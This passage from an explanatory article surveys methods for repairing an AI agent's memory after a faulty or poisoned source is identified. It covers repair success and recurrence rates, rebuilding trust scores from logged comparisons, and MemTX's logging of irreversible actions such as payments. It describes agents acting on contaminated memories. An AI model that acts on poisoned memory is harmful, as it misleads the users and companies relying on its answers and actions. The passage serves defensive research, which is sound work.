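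In tests where the faulty memory had already been identified, this method corrected the agent's answer in 85.3% of 150 cases and kept every harmless memory. But the failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again. Using a language model to choose what to repair corrected fewer answers (77.3%), but the failure came back less often (12.1%).

Zhao and colleagues' more cautious method first withdraws everything that descends from the bad source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and checks each result before the agent can use it. If the record of links is complete, the agent never sees an affected item during the repair. However, the method restored only between 5.1% and 45.1% of the items it classified as repairable, depending on the benchmark and the type of change.

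Trust scores need a similar recalculation. If the agent has a log of the directory's ten comparisons, it can find the three matches with false accounts, count them as errors and recalculate the rating. If it has stored only "90% reliable", it can't tell how much to lower the rating. Success counters likewise need a list of the tasks they counted.

Actions are harder to withdraw than beliefs. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revokes beliefs based on a withdrawn memory and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It marks reversible actions for reversal and logs the others as permanent. A payment to account 4471 might be permanent, but the company could use the log to find which payments to report to its bank. The system can't repair anything that has no recorded link to the bad memory, such as a database entry an employee typed in after reading the agent's answer.
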